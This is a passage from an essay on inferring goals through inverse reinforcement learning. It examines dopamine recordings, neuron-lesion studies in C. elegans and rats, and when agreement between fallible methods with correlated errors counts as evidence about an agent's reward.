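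An experimenter could learn more from dopamine recordings by surprising the animal. Suppose the animal waits in a corridor where nothing is rewarding, and a door opens at random into A or B. The difference between the two prediction errors is then γ times the difference in value between the rooms. The prediction error on arriving in B should be 0.5 higher than on arriving in A under the original reward, and 4.5 lower under the shaped one. The recording helps distinguish the two rewards here because the experimenter has also changed the environment.

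This works only if dopamine reflects a single total reward. *Reward Bases* gives preliminary evidence that some dopamine neurons respond mainly to prediction errors about one type of reward, and cites a study in which neurons' responses to food were uncorrelated with their responses to water. A recording could then show how an animal values food and how it values water, but not how it trades one against the other. Even a perfect record of a reward signal may not reveal a goal, just as knowing the reward used to train an AI model may not reveal the model's goal.

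### Worms without particular neurons

An experimenter can also change the animal and see whether the inferred strategy changes with it. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) did this with the worm *C. elegans* in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*. Worms raised with food at a constant temperature move towards that temperature when placed on a temperature gradient, while starved worms avoid it.

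Yamaguchi and colleagues raised worms at 20°C and tracked 80 to 150 at a time on plates with three different temperature ranges. Their behavioural model assumes that a worm tends to keep going as it was, and pays a cost for steering towards better states:

π(s′ | s) proportional to P(s′ | s) exp(v(s′))

Here P describes how the worm would move without steering. The value of a state is v, and a state consists of the current temperature and its rate of change.

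The values inferred for fed worms mainly favoured two behaviours. One was warming when the worm was below 20°C and cooling when it was above, which the researchers call directed migration. The other was moving along a line of constant temperature. Starved worms used only the temperature itself, not its rate of change.

Several of the study's checks rely on the same behavioural model. For fed worms, a model with both temperature and its rate of change predicted held-out movements better than one with temperature alone, and simulated worms gathered near 20°C. The researchers also ruled out random movement as the source of the two features. These results support the fitted description, but they could all hold even if the worms weren't maximising anything.

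Worms with missing or impaired neurons provide more independent evidence. Both features remained in worms without the ASI neurons, which normally detect chemicals. By studying worms with impaired AFD neurons, which sense temperature, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that directed migration depends on AFD. Earlier experiments had shown that AFD responds to changes in temperature, which is the information the inferred strategy requires.

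The agreement is not fully independent, because Yamaguchi and colleagues included the rate of change in their model on the basis of those earlier findings about AFD. They also relied on the behavioural model again to infer the strategies of the altered worms. If losing a neuron makes a worm turn more often without affecting what it is heading for, fitting a model that assumes normal drift could wrongly indicate a change in strategy.

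The experiment also doesn't separate the worm's goal from its knowledge. A worm without AFD might still get more reward at 20°C but be unable to tell whether it is getting closer. The inferred preference for warming would disappear whether the worm had lost the goal or only the information it needs to pursue it. Damaging a sensor therefore gives good evidence about what information a strategy uses, but much weaker evidence about the reward behind it.

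A later study, *Starvation transforms signal encoding in C. elegans thermoresponsive neurons*, found that worms rely on different neurons when they reverse away from heat. Removing AFD had no significant effect. Removing another type of neuron, AWC, nearly abolished the response, and removing ASI mattered mainly after prolonged starvation. This doesn't contradict Yamaguchi and colleagues, because escaping heat is a different task from finding a preferred temperature. According to the study, removing neurons may also affect a worm's development indirectly, so a change in behaviour may not come from the missing neuron alone.

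Combining recordings with an intervention can rule out some accidental correlations. AZoLifeSciences' *Researchers Reveal How the Brain Forms Hidden-State Inferences* (2025) describes work by Schiereck and colleagues on rats that had learned to infer which rewards were available. The researchers recorded more than 10,000 neurons and found that the trained rats could no longer make these inferences when the orbitofrontal cortex was disrupted. The recorded activity alone could have been a by-product of the inference, but the effect of the disruption suggests that the inference depends on this part of the brain. Again, the result concerns the rats' beliefs, not how much they want each reward.

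### When agreement counts

A sceptic can object that interpreting these measurements also requires assumptions, just as inferring rewards from behaviour does. To use a self-report, the analyst needs a theory of how people know and describe their wants. To read a dopamine signal as a reward prediction error, the analyst needs a theory of dopamine. Removing a neuron is informative only if the analyst knows what else the removal changed. Each theory needs evidence, and interpreting that evidence requires another theory.

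Two fallible methods can support each other if their errors are unrelated, even when neither has been proved reliable. Suppose a demonstrator has one of ten equally likely goals. IRL picks the right goal 60% of the time, and so does a questionnaire. When either is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the other nine. If the errors are unrelated, the methods agree on the right goal 36% of the time and on the same wrong goal less than 2% of the time. A goal that both methods pick is therefore right about 95% of the time.

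I think this reply answers the general objection, but the 95% figure holds only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. If a false assumption leads both methods to the same wrong goal in 30% of cases, while each is still right 60% of the time overall, then a goal that both pick is right only about 63% of the time.

A check can share errors with the inference it is meant to test. If researchers train a decoder to find the beliefs that a behavioural model inferred, they may mistake a correlate of a wrong belief for confirmation of it. If they estimate an animal's expectations from its choices and use them to convert dopamine measurements into reward estimates, an error in the choice model will affect both results. *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* applies IRL to neural activity, on the assumption that a network of neurons performs its function as well as its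 constraints allow. If an analyst used that method to check a reward inferred from behaviour assumed to be optimal, both inferences would assume optimality, one in the neurons and the other in the demonstrator's behaviour. Self-reports can also share errors with the inference when people work out what they want by watching what they do.

Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence when there are fewer possible goals. With only two, the two unrelated methods above would agree on the wrong goal 16% of the time, and when they agreed, they would be right only 69% of the time.

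Armstrong and Mindermann's example requires choosing between a planner and reward and the same pair reversed, and here the errors of the different methods are completely correlated. Neither stated preferences nor dopamine recordings can distinguish the two pairs. Researchers call juice a reward in a dopamine experiment because thirsty animals work to get it, which assumes that animals pursue what is good for them. If that normative assumption were wrong, IRL, questionnaires and dopamine recordings would all point to the opposite of the true goal.
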